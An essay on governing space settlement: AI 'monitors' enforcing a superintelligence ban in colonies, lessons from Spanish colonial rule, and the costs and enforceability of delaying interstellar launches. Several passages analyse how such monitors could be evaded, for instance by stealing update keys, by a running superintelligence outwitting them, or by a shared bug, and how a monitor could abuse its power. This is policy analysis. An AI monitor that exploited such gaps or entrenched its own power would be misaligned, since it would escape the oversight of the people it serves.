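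The monitor would then need the means to cut off a data centre's power, close a factory and keep ships on the ground. Forethought wants it to maintain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that nobody in the colony could defeat it. The monitor could lose that advantage quickly. If it began with nine-tenths of the colony's power supply and added none, while the settlers' share doubled every year, they would overtake it in little more than three years. To keep its lead, the monitor could claim part of everything the colony built, or install a cut-off switch in every power station, which would take far fewer resources. Either way, it would have to stop settlers from building power stations in secret.

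A monitor would have a great advantage over a fleet from Earth because it would control the colony from the first factory onwards. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever controls a colony first is hard to dislodge.

But using a superintelligent monitor to enforce a ban on superintelligence would put a superintelligence in every colony from the day it was founded, and people would have to trust it. A less capable monitor might be enough, since a program needs little intelligence to cut the power when a data centre exceeds its limit. It would have to act before the forbidden AI was finished, though, because a superintelligence that was already running would probably outwit it. Settlers might also invent a kind of computer that the monitor didn't recognise.

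### Stone's six requirements

Stone's first essay lists six requirements for a government that could prevent galaxy-wide disasters. According to a comment in the discussion *Probability of s-risk*, Stone first described such a government but "hated the implications for liberalism" and replaced the description with the list. The table compares each requirement with what a ban on dangerous AI would need.

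| What Stone's government must do | What a ban on dangerous AI needs |
|---|---|
| Spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them | A monitor on every ship |
| Be impossible to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid | The same, if one hostile AI could destroy every colony; if defence wins, the galaxy could survive a few failures |
| Know every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering | Knowledge of how people can build, copy or receive dangerous AI |
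| Be able to observe any activity on those routes | A view of chips, large computers and their power supplies |
| Have the power to stop anyone from causing such a disaster or such suffering | The power to shut down computers and factories and to hold ships |
| Find emerging alien civilisations, and join or work with them | Nothing, if the ban binds only settlers from Earth |

Stone says that a government with all the knowledge and power on the list would basically be God. Enforcing a ban on AI would require much less of both, mainly because enforcers would know roughly what to look for. Stone assumes that the essay names fewer than half of the real dangers to a galactic civilisation, so a government that had to prevent them all would need to anticipate physics that nobody has discovered. Enforcers of an AI ban would also have to keep up with new inventions, but only in computing.

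A monitor's job would also be much easier if it did not have to prevent suffering, because that would require judging whether the minds inside a computer were in pain, which takes far closer inspection than checking the size of a training run. But a monitor that enforced only a ban on AI would not protect people in a colony like the one Aviel Parrack fears, where the rulers torture the inhabitants behind defences that no outsider can break.

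### Colonies with less power to do harm

Toby Ord's proposals, made in a comment on the same essay, would give a monitor less to do. His common constitution, which restricts what colonies may do to one another, would need an extra clause to cover AI. It would take few resources to send, but without enforcement it would restrain only those willing to follow it.

His other suggestion, to limit most settlements to robots, low-tech communities or people in virtual worlds, works better against some dangers than against AI. A robot outpost has no human rebels, but it has computers and automated factories that a rebel from elsewhere could use. Virtual worlds need enormous computers, which would be useful to a forbidden project. Low-tech settlers would still depend on machines for air and warmth. In each case the colony is harmless only as long as nobody can alter the machines that run it, and machines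 that prevent their own alteration already do much of what a monitor would do.

Stone has suggested other alternatives to independent colonies. Probes could collect resources and bring them back to the solar system, where everyone could stay in contact. Or a machine less capable than a general AI could travel to each star with fixed blueprints, build a home for digital minds and do nothing else. Both would greatly reduce the number of places where a violation could begin, but would also rule out most of what people hope to gain from settling space, including the freedom to live under a different government.

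### How Spain governed from a distance

Governments have ruled through distant delegates before. Spain held most of its American territory for about three centuries, although sending a letter to a colonial official and getting a reply took one to two years. *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), a translation of a 1960 article, explains how the system worked.

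The Spanish Crown distrusted its officials, so it deliberately gave them overlapping powers. A viceroy governed alongside an *audiencia*, a high court that also advised him, while the treasury and the Church had their own hierarchies. All of them could write directly to the Council of the Indies, which supervised the colonies from Spain, so a viceroy couldn't suppress complaints about himself. When an official left his post, a judge held a public inquiry into his conduct, the *residencia*, and could fine or imprison him. The Council could also order a *visita*, a secret investigation, at any time during an official's term. The Marquess of Montesclaros, a viceroy of Peru, was unimpressed by both procedures and compared them to gusts of wind in a town square, which stir up dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads.

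Officials could also legally put off an order from Spain. If they thought it would cause injustice or unrest, they declared "I obey but do not execute", explained their reasons to the Council and waited for an answer. If the Council repeated the order, they could use the formula again. Phelan describes its use as frequent but gives no count. He writes that the colonists broke the rules on Indigenous labour more often than they kept them.

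In 1601 and 1609, for example, the Spanish Crown ordered drastic cuts in the work that Indigenous people in Mexico had to do for the colonists. Epidemics had killed a large part of the Indigenous population, and the Crown wanted to protect the survivors. The viceroys and judges in Mexico expected the reform to turn a food shortage in the cities into a famine, so they formally accepted the orders but did not carry them out.

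An earlier reform, the New Laws of 1542, banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and limited the colonists' rights to their labour. Settlers in Peru rebelled, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. By then the Crown had already withdrawn the rule the settlers hated most, which would have stopped them from passing those rights to their heirs. The ban on slavery survived, but *Why Indigenous Slavery Continued in Spanish America after the New Laws* lists several exceptions, including one for the Mapuche of Chile and another that let Indigenous elites keep enemy captives.

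The supervisors gradually became less independent of the people they supervised. Local power began to replace royal power during the seventeenth century, according to the encyclopedia article *Government, Colonial, in Spanish America*. The Crown also sold offices, including seats on the audiencias. Guardado (2025) found that the lower posts an audiencia supervised became much more valuable when more of its judges had bought their seats, as one would expect if those judges were less strict. The change was reversible. In the late eighteenth century the Crown sent out a new corps of provincial governors, the intendants. *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire* (Chiovelli, Fergusson and colleagues, 2024) found that the intendants raised revenue considerably and weakened the hold of local elites.

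### Where the comparison fails

An AI monitor would be a more reliable enforcer than a viceroy, provided that its makers had given it the right goals. A viceroy had a career, a family and debts, and he lived among the people he was supposed to restrain. A monitor would have no use for a bribe and no relatives in the colony, and its designers could test thousands of copies before departure. Unlike the viceroy in Peru, it would also command more force than the settlers.

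But much of Spain's control depended on officials being replaceable. They served for a few years, hoped for a better post and faced an inquiry at the end. Nobody could replace a monitor that was stronger than its colony, and the threat of an inquiry would do little to restrain a machine meant to stay for a million years.

Phelan also argues that the gap between the law and what people did was a necessary part of the system. The Council knew little about local conditions and issued contradictory rules, so officials had to choose which to enforce, and their objections often shaped the next set of orders. A ban on AI may leave no room for such discretion, since a single official who set it aside could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. But a monitor that could never set an order aside would have carried out the labour reforms of 1601 even if they had starved the cities. In the Spanish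 case, though, local discretion also harmed Indigenous workers.

Spain's practice of having officials watch one another might be worth adopting, but copies of one AI would be poor checks on each other. Forethought warns that a single bug could affect every monitor at once. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that lets a forbidden project through, and that flaws in different designs are independent. If all colonies use the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every monitor has the flaw. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, there is practically no chance that all are flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10 per cent. Using several designs is therefore safer if a violation ruins only the colony where it happens, but more dangerous if one violation can destroy everyone.

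A colony could instead have three monitors of different designs, each able to stop a project by itself. All three would be flawed only once in a million cases. But if each also had a 1 per cent chance of abusing its power, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

### A ruler nobody could remove

The political objection is that such a monitor would hold more power than any government in history and, unlike a human dictator, would not die of old age. Stone admits that the system has "very authoritarian vibes". Parrack, who came to favour strong government in space, still worries that such a government might become corrupt or incompetent and be impossible to overthrow.

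A monitor could do harm even if it never rebelled against its makers. Whoever sent its instructions could use it against their opponents, because equipment that finds a hidden data centre can also find a hidden printing press. Forethought makes a similar point about present governments, which could turn tools for catching terrorists against dissidents, and concludes that no government should have this power today. The monitor might also enforce a mistaken ban while colonists died of diseases that the forbidden AI could safely have cured.

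Forethought replies that the monitor could have very narrow powers, preventing harm on a galactic scale and leaving the inhabitants to govern themselves in every other way. It could be strict about the worst dangers and lax about lesser ones. But in Forethought's own outline, the monitor would also enforce property rights, prevent astronomical suffering, police contracts between star systems if the parties wished, and perhaps collect taxes. Each of these duties gives it a reason to look into more of people's lives.

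Narrow powers also have a drawback, since the monitor would not protect the colonists from a human tyrant. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* uses the history of small colonial settlements to examine which kind of authoritarian rule is most likely to arise in space. If some kind is likely, many colonists would live under a dictator whether or not a monitor was there to enforce a ban on AI.

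Jacob Watts, another commenter on Stone's essay, proposes a monitor that would immediately delete everything irrelevant to superweapons and would only raise an alarm, leaving others to use force. It would also watch people in proportion to the harm they could do, so it would scrutinize the head of an automated research company closely but would have no need to read a farmer's diary. Stone doubted that help could arrive in time if someone was about to trigger vacuum decay. An alarm would be enough to stop a forbidden AI project that needed a year, provided a local police force answered it. If the police belonged to the group behind the project, the alarm would achieve nothing, and the nearest honest force might be light-years away.

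The colonists would also need assurance that the monitor would stay within its limits. Parrack imagines "servant angels", machines with great force but few permissions, whose workings anyone could check. Forethought hopes for AI systems that are provably secure and have precisely defined tasks, and would probably oppose the idea without such guarantees. Researchers are still far from being able to read a current model's goals from its weights, so by Forethought's test nobody should build a nightwatchman yet. A mathematical proof that the monitor followed its written rules would not show that the rules were wise. Full openness would also let the monitor's enemies study its workings and look for things it might miss.

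### Who may change the rules

The usual protection against a bad law is the power to change it. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the monitors, for example after a vote of everyone living in space or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Parrack would define "catastrophe" and "tyranny" at the start but let later generations amend the definitions. Stone imagines sending the changes out from a central point as a software update that spreads at the speed of light.

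Any process for amending the code could also be used to evade it. Forethought accepts that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue groups find loopholes or rewrite it. A group that wanted a forbidden AI wouldn't have to defeat the monitor if it could steal the key that authenticates updates. If digital people could vote, a colony might even be able to change the code without cheating, by copying its citizens until they outnumbered everyone else.

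Distance makes the dilemma worse. If colonies across the galaxy voted on a rule change, it would take about 150,000 years to send out the proposal from the centre, collect the votes and announce the result. Letting each colony amend its own rules would be much quicker, but the colony that most wanted a forbidden AI would then decide for itself whether to allow it.

A partial answer is to make some rule changes easier than others. Monitors could accept a new prohibition quickly but lift an old one only after a long delay and with the agreement of many colonies. That would make the ban hard to evade, but prohibitions would accumulate, and a government that wanted to oppress its colonies could do so mainly by adding more. A better rule might allow quick changes in both directions to technical details, such as how many chips count as a large computer, within limits that only the slow procedure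 could alter. People would still have to live with any serious mistake in those limits for a very long time.

Forethought also suggests that the monitors could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had cut distant groups of galaxies off from one another. Most of the lives that will ever be lived might come after that. Jelle Donders, commenting on Stone's essay, estimates that our own group of galaxies will be isolated in 100 to 150 billion years, around ten times the present age of the universe. Gravity will hold the galaxies within our group together, so their inhabitants could still endanger one another after the monitors had switched off.

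### Cooperation without communication

Some of Stone's readers wondered whether distant societies could keep an agreement without monitors or messages. In "acausal trade", two parties cooperate by predicting each other. If each colony could model the other's reasoning well enough to know whether it would keep the ban, each might keep it on the condition that the other does, without exchanging any signal. Sharmake, a commenter on Stone's essay, suggested that this could wholly replace the communication empires have needed to suppress rebellions. Stone doubted that anyone could be confident enough in acausal trade to rely on it for survival, and couldn't imagine humans doing it if they spread out before they had superintelligence.

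Accurate predictions would need detailed simulations of a whole society, probably run by the kind of AI that a ban would forbid. The predictions would also help only with colonies that valued the cooperation their neighbours offered. If a colony wanted a superintelligence more than anything its neighbours could do for it, the neighbours might predict the violation perfectly but have nobody there to stop it.

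## Should settlement wait until advanced AI is governed well?

Everyone who would have to accept a ban on superintelligence now lives on one planet, where people can exchange messages in a fraction of a second. After settlement, a new rule would need the agreement of colonies whose replies might take years or millennia to arrive. Stone therefore proposes banning interstellar travel until humanity knows how to prevent galaxy-wide disasters and how to govern a galaxy. Stone also gave "we have no idea what we're doing" as a reason to stay home, in reply to a commenter who doubted the proposal.

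### The case for waiting

80,000 Hours warns that ungoverned settlement could make agreement harder. It also thinks governments might agree more easily about distant stars than about mining asteroids, because no government can count on lasting long enough to profit from another solar system, so it gives up little by being generous about one. 80,000 Hours says this may not hold in practice, but if it does, the best time to write rules for other solar systems is before anyone has a stake in them.

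Settlers would take any mistake in those rules with them. A short burst of launches could send self-replicating probes to most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and some of these are too far away for settlers ever to consult Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Settlers who went more than half that far could never report back, because the expansion of the universe would carry Earth away faster than their message could approach it. About seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that halfway point.

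Waiting would also give people time to get help from AI. If researchers learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intended, it could search draft constitutions for loopholes and design better monitors than anyone can design now. Stone thinks humanity may need a superintelligence before leaving Earth, because people could not foresee enough of the dangers without one. But a society that waited for a superintelligence's help would have to lift its ban on superintelligence at home before it launched its first ship.

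Toby Ord and William MacAskill have a broader reason for a pause. They propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, settles its values before taking irreversible steps. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord places it after "existential security", when people have made extinction or permanent collapse very unlikely. *Quotes about the long reflection* gives the decision whether to spread to the stars as an example of what might justify such a period. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths, including "thousands or millions of years" and MacAskill's "perhaps... a million years". MacAskill's later *How to make the future better* more modestly suggests delaying widespread settlement and resource extraction to keep humanity's options open.

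A reflection might take less time than these figures suggest. Digital minds that thought a thousand times as fast as people could fit 10,000 years of debate into ten years. But they would be very advanced AI, which a strict ban might forbid.

### What a wait would cost

Unused stars are radiating energy that could have supported people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, assuming it contains about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

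Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying settlement by a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while a disaster that prevented settlement would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

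Ord's paper gives reason to think the unused starlight matters even less. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation that could use this energy would lose little by letting starlight escape while it waited.

The galaxies themselves are a more permanent loss. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, about three of the nearly 20 billion reachable galaxies pass out of reach every year. That reduces the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion. Suppose humanity now has a chance *P* of settling space successfully, and the value of success is proportional to the volume it can reach. A wait of *t* years is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about

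*P × t / 5,000,000,000*

The last column of the table assumes that *P* is 50 per cent.

| Wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Rise in the chance of success that repays the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 0.0001 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 percentage points |

Waiting about 50 million years would put 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put 20 per cent out of reach. These proportions are nearly the same for ships at any speed from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. Waiting might even increase what humanity could reach by allowing time to build faster ships, since a 1 per cent increase in speed would put about 3 per cent more galaxies within range. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste".

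The figures depend on dark energy, which drives the acceleration, staying constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, no galaxy would pass permanently out of reach, and even less would be lost by waiting.

They also count people who may never exist. Someone who cares only about people alive now has more reason to hurry, as Bostrom points out, because those people can enjoy the benefits of advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. Such a person would have to weigh the danger of a worldwide catastrophe against the near certainty of death from old age. But they most urgently need better medicine, and a ban on interstellar launches wouldn't delay that, although a ban on the AI that might discover it could.

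Waiting a century or two may not delay settlement, because nobody can yet launch a ship to settle another star. Stone cites forecasts from the website Metaculus, with a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission and a 25 per cent chance that it leaves by 2116. MacAskill expects events to move faster. In his essay for Forethought on the lasting effects of present actions, he includes widespread settlement of space among the events fairly likely within our lifetimes.

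### The case against waiting

A single disaster on Earth could end humanity while it waits to settle space. Rendall suspects that new dangers are multiplying so quickly that humanity is doomed in the long run without a "real game-changer", and sees settlement as a candidate. Ord's estimate of the natural risk implies a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction or permanent collapse during a wait of 100 years and 1 per cent during 10,000 years. If settlement could remove that risk, the expected loss from staying on one planet would be thousands of times greater than the loss from galaxies moving out of reach during the wait. Human-made dangers could be far worse. A risk of 1 per cent per century would add up to a 63 per cent chance of disaster within 10,000 years.

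A reflection lasting tens of thousands of years would therefore be reckless unless humanity first made itself much safer. Its supporters agree, so they put existential security first. But *Long reflection* reports the objection that almost eliminating these risks would require large, irreversible decisions, including some about settling space. If humanity needs settlements to be safe, it can't postpone all settlement until the reflection is over.

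A country that waits while its rivals launch may find the nearest stars already taken, and if they are easy to defend, it may never gain control of them. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly if nearly everyone waits, and 80,000 Hours doubts that states and companies would agree to a serious delay.

Aliens are harder to bargain with, and they might give no useful warning. A civilisation spreading at 90 per cent of the speed of light would have covered nine-tenths of the distance to Earth before the first light from its expansion arrived, so humanity couldn't safely wait for signs of a rival before setting out. Still, a moderate delay would lose little unless the aliens were close. Suppose human settlers leaving on time would meet alien settlers a billion light-years away in every direction, with both sides travelling at almost the speed of light. If the humans left a million years late, they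 would meet the aliens half a million light-years closer to Earth, and humanity would lose about 0.15 per cent of the volume it could have settled.

80,000 Hours considers intelligent life exceptionally rare. In *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire...*, Rogelberg (2026) reports from the Davos meeting that Musk thinks it very unlikely that any exists beyond Earth. If they are right, humanity has less reason to race to settle space, but its extinction on Earth would be a greater loss.

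Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's future as an existential disaster, even if nobody dies. A permanent ban on settlement would meet that definition. The same arithmetic that favours safety over speed implies that a 1 per cent chance of a temporary ban becoming permanent would be as bad as delaying settlement by 50 million years.

That chance may be well above 1 per cent. A government able to stop every launch could also stop its opponents from leaving, and it would benefit from declaring that the time to settle had not yet come. If AI institutions can keep the same rules for a million years, they can keep a ban on departure just as long. Such a government might also distort the reflection by suppressing ideas that threatened it. Even in a free society, the ideas that spread most easily might prevail over the best ones.

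Jelle Donders, who commented on Stone's essay, thinks waiting is clearly good until humanity can build probes that travel at more than half the speed of light, and much less clearly good after that. Very fast probes might stay ahead of a disaster that spread from behind them at the speed of light, so launching them early would offer some protection. Another commenter, Dan Keys, showed that this protection is weaker than Donders first supposed. Two probes that leave Earth in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light separate at 94 per cent of it, not 140 per cent, so a signal or a disaster can still pass between them. The expansion of the universe would put them beyond each other's reach only after about 20 billion years.

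### Would Mars be a refuge from AI?

Accounts differ on how AI entered Musk's thinking about Mars. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and later talked with him in the canteen of SpaceX's rocket factory. Musk explained that Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, to monitor its work.

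This version leaves out the point about AI following the settlers. In the New York Times account that Gizmodo retells, Hassabis answers that Musk's plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

In 2017 Musk was still describing a settlement as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017). In 2023 he told Isaacson that, with AI coming, getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". The investor Peter Thiel, quoted in UnHerd (2025), says Musk came to believe in 2024 that "the woke AI would follow you to Mars", reportedly because of a conversation with Hassabis.

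Hassabis's objection is sound if the danger is a superintelligence that tries to eliminate people or take all available resources. Its messages could reach Mars within 22 minutes and its machines within months. To survive, the colony would have to live without supplies from Earth, refuse every transmission and defend itself against a stronger enemy. It would also need its own effective ban on superintelligence, or the settlers could build one themselves.

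The refuge would probably also be ready too late. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, superintelligence may follow automated coding by only a few years. AI could help build the colony faster, but settlers would then depend on the technology they were trying to escape.

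A Mars settlement would be more useful against disasters that AI helped to cause but in which no AI was pursuing people. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a pandemic, the voyage of six to nine months would act as a quarantine. A nuclear war started by a faulty warning system would stay on Earth. Stone still doubts that such disasters are a strong reason to settle quickly, because almost none would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. Well-stocked shelters on Earth could protect people sooner and at much lower cost.

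### Waiting for Mars and waiting for the stars

If settlement of the solar system were postponed, people alive today would go without space-based industry, and humanity would remain exposed to asteroids and other disasters on a single planet. 80,000 Hours adds that growth in space might reduce conflict if people would otherwise fight over what they had in a stagnating economy on Earth. Delaying interstellar launches by a century, however, would put only one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of reach, and almost no one alive today would lose anything.

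A settlement on the Moon or Mars that still needs chips from Earth leaves time to change the rules, but a self-replicating probe on its way to another star may not. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for interstellar launches, while small, nearby settlements could go ahead under inspection.

This division is imperfect, because a country or company that seized enough of the solar system's resources to dominate everyone else would also have the energy for interstellar launches. A sensible delay would therefore have to cover very large industry in space, but not a few thousand people on Mars.

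A Mars colony becomes a useful backup for humanity at roughly the point when it can survive without Earth, but according to Daniel Deudney's argument, that is also when Earth loses control of it. A possible compromise is a colony that can produce its own food, air and simple machines but has to import advanced chips. It could survive the loss of Earth, though with difficulty, and until then it would find it hard to build a forbidden AI.

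Some interstellar launches might also be less final than others. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring that uncrewed missions can respond to messages from Earth after departure. A radio message can overtake a ship, so people on Earth could change their minds for a while after launch. For a probe travelling to Proxima Centauri, they would have 4.2 years at half the speed of light but only 16 days at 99 per cent of it, the same warning a defender would get of a projectile. Slow probes are therefore much safer first steps than fast ones, provided that nobody has disabled the receiver and that the transmitter is controlled by someone who should have that power.

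### When would the wait end?

Stone would delay settlement until humanity had solved the problem of galactic government. Taken literally, that might mean waiting forever, because one of Stone's six requirements is that the government know every route to a galactic disaster, and nobody could be certain that a list of such routes was complete.

A good record on Earth wouldn't be enough either. If a regime has operated for *n* years without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about *3/n* per year. After a flawless century, the true rate could still be 3 per cent a year. If a hundred settlements in the solar system each had a flawless century, the upper limit would fall to 0.03 per cent a year. But if one violation could destroy everyone, 1,000 colonies that had to maintain a ban for a million years would each need a failure rate of about one in 100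 billion per year, some 30 million times lower than that limit.

No trial could demonstrate that, so "governed well" would have to rest partly on understanding why the regime works. For a ban on dangerous AI, reasonable conditions for ending the wait would be:

- Inspectors on Earth can find and stop forbidden projects, including those of the most powerful states, and have proved it against projects that testers hid from them.
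- Researchers can read an AI's goals well enough to know how a monitor would behave in situations unlike its training.
- The same rules have worked for decades in settlements within the solar system, at least one of which could have defied Earth.
- People can correct the rules after departure, but no single government can rewrite them.
- Either a violation in one colony can't destroy the others, or the monitors are reliable enough for a world in which it can.

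If humanity decided to build a superintelligence and use it to design institutions for space, the second condition would have to hold before anyone switched it on. If the ban remained, humanity would have to meet every condition with the help of weaker AI, and the wait might be much longer.

Somebody would also have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and a government that benefited from the ban would be a poor judge. One safeguard is to let the ban lapse every fifty years unless a large majority of countries renews it. But a few countries eager to launch could then block renewal, and a premature launch might be impossible to undo.

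Calculating the value of delay gives only a rough guide to when to leave. If *P*, the chance of success, is 50 per cent and settlements in the solar system have removed most natural risk, waiting another century is worthwhile if it raises *P* by more than 0.000001 percentage points. Almost any progress would meet that standard, so a civilisation that followed it strictly could wait for millions of years. If each century also brought a 0.1 per cent chance that some ruler would permanently block departure, waiting would have to raise *P* by at least 0.05 percentage points per century. It could easily do that in the early decades, when researchers are still learning how to align AI and inspect chips. Once progress fell below that rate, leaving would be safer.

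## Could a delay of settlement be enforced?

For now, a ban on settling other stars needs no enforcement, because nobody can build a ship that could get there. Enforcement becomes a problem once leaving takes so few resources that many people could attempt it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) concludes that a civilisation able to capture most of the Sun's light could send probes to every galaxy within their range, using about six hours of the Sun's output.

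### From one star to every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg consider any machine that fits known physics and that people could plausibly build one day. They assume engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. A small acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak, a large structure powered by sunlight, so they think a self-replicating machine of 30 grams, including its AI, is reasonable. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a design from 1980.

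The energy would come from a Dyson swarm built out of the planet Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, turn the rock into solar collectors and put these in orbit to power more mining. Mercury would be used up after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Magnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, so each probe would carry only fuel for braking. It would fly straight to its target galaxy, land on an asteroid or planet, and build the industry to settle the rest of that galaxy.

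Dust would destroy many of the fastest probes, so Armstrong and Sandberg plan for 40 of them per galaxy, but only two of each slower kind.

| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Share of light speed | Bright galaxies within range | Probes | Launch time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 230 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
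| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

Probes without a rocket would work only for the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would have slowed them by the time they arrived. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take 750 to 11,400 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so the probes might have to start from staging points thousands of light-years away. The estimate of 31 years to dismantle Mercury also looks optimistic. The swarm's power would have to double about 55 times in that period, or about once every seven months. At Binder's rate of one doubling every year or two, the work would take 55 to 110 years.

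### What the first launches would look like

With humanity's present power supply, launching the fusion probes would take more than four billion years, so early missions would be few and probably slow. Charlie Stross, cited in an overview from the Global Priorities Project, estimates that accelerating a two-tonne craft to a tenth of light speed would take at least 10^18 joules, about a day of the world's energy use, and that stopping it would take as much again. A ship of 1,000 tonnes, perhaps enough for a small crew, would need about 260 days of present energy use to reach that speed. No government could miss a project of that size. People might also oppose such missions, according to the overview, because the equipment for gathering so much energy could be used as a weapon.

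A very small probe would need much less energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a 30-gram replicator travelling at half light speed would weigh about 20 kilograms at launch, including the fusion rocket to slow it down. A group with 100 gigawatts of power could collect the energy in about two months, even if its launcher wasted half of it. A company might have that much power long before anyone dismantled a planet.

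Hiding the launch would be harder. If the probe could withstand 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly what an artillery shell endures, a magnetic gun would have to be about 140 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun. It would supply the probe with energy for half an hour, at about eight times the rate humanity now uses it. A laser wouldn't need a barrel, but its beam would have to follow the probe over the same distance. Lower acceleration would require less power but a much longer beam.

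### Catching a ship that has left

Suppose a ship leaves at speed *u*, and enforcers send a faster one at speed *v* after a delay of *L* years. The pursuer draws level after travelling for

*u × L / (v − u)* years

The last column of the table gives the longest head start that would still let the pursuer reach Proxima Centauri first.

| Speeds, as shares of light speed | Head start | Pursuer draws level after | Distance from Earth | Longest head start to Proxima |
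|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, chased at 0.5 | 20 years | 5 years | 2.5 light-years | 34 years |
| 0.5, chased at 0.99 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 light-year | 4.2 years |
| 0.9, chased at 0.99 | 1 year | 10 years | 9.9 light-years | 5 months |
| 0.99, chased at 0.999 | 1 year | 110 years | 110 light-years | 2 weeks |

Stone argues that the first interstellar launch need not be the point of no return, because later ships could overtake it and the first settlers probably wouldn't hurry on to another star. That holds for a slow ship with a crew, since enforcers could spend three decades developing a better engine and still arrive first. But a ship travelling at 0.9 of light speed with a year's head start would reach Proxima seven months before a pursuer travelling at 0.99. In a later comment, Stone accepts that catching up would become difficult if the settlers built self-replicating probes.

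A pursuer that caught up with a ship would still have to stop it. At half light speed, it would pass a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed with a relative speed of 42 per cent of light speed, and it would have to cancel that difference to put inspectors on board. Destroying the ship would be easier, since a one-gram pellet from the pursuer would hit it with the energy of 2,200 tonnes of TNT, but that would kill settlers who might have harmed nobody. The pursuer would also have to find the ship. If the ship had changed its sideways speed by one metre a second soon after launch, it would be 790,000 kilometres from its expected position 25 years later, about twice the distance to the Moon. It might be simpler to overtake the ship and wait at its destination, if the pursuer could brake.

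None of this would work against a mass launch. Enforcers would have to chase up to 165 billion probes, nearly all of them too fast to catch in time, so the expansion could not be stopped after launch.

Armstrong and Sandberg also expect some criminal or oppressed groups to flee. If such a group headed for a distant galaxy fast enough, the expansion of the universe could put it beyond reach before anyone discovered which way it had gone. They suggest that a dominant power could prevent this by stationing "police probes" across most of the universe first. The power would then be enforcing a ban on settlement by sending machines almost everywhere. It would also need AI monitors that stayed reliable for billions of years, and one purpose of the delay is to give people time to learn how to make them.

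### Who would have to agree

At first, only a few governments would have to agree to a delay, above all those of the United States and China, because they control most of the large rockets. As the economy grew, more groups would be able to break the agreement. If humanity used a thousand times as much energy as now, anyone who controlled a thousandth of it could accelerate the 1,000-tonne ship in under nine months. The delay would hold only if every group that wanted to go was persuaded not to or stopped. Armstrong and Sandberg name several that might want to go, including some religious groups, space enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, and utilitarians hoping to spread value across the universe.

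The temptation is greatest when everyone else obeys. Suppose a group would gain *G* from a successful launch and lose *L* if somebody stopped it. Launching is worthwhile for the group unless the chance of being stopped is above

*G / (G + L)*

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter a group from launching. If the gain is a thousand times the loss, enforcers have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. When first claims are permanent, the gain could include whole galaxies, while the penalties available on Earth stay the same. A mass launch makes deterrence harder still, because it sends probes to every target at once. With equally fast probes, a rival that launched a month earlier would reach every galaxy a month earlier.

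This matters only if those in power want distant galaxies. Present governments can't count on lasting long enough to profit from them, but MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay on path-dependence that technology might let people live indefinitely, which would give rulers a selfish reason to care about the far future.

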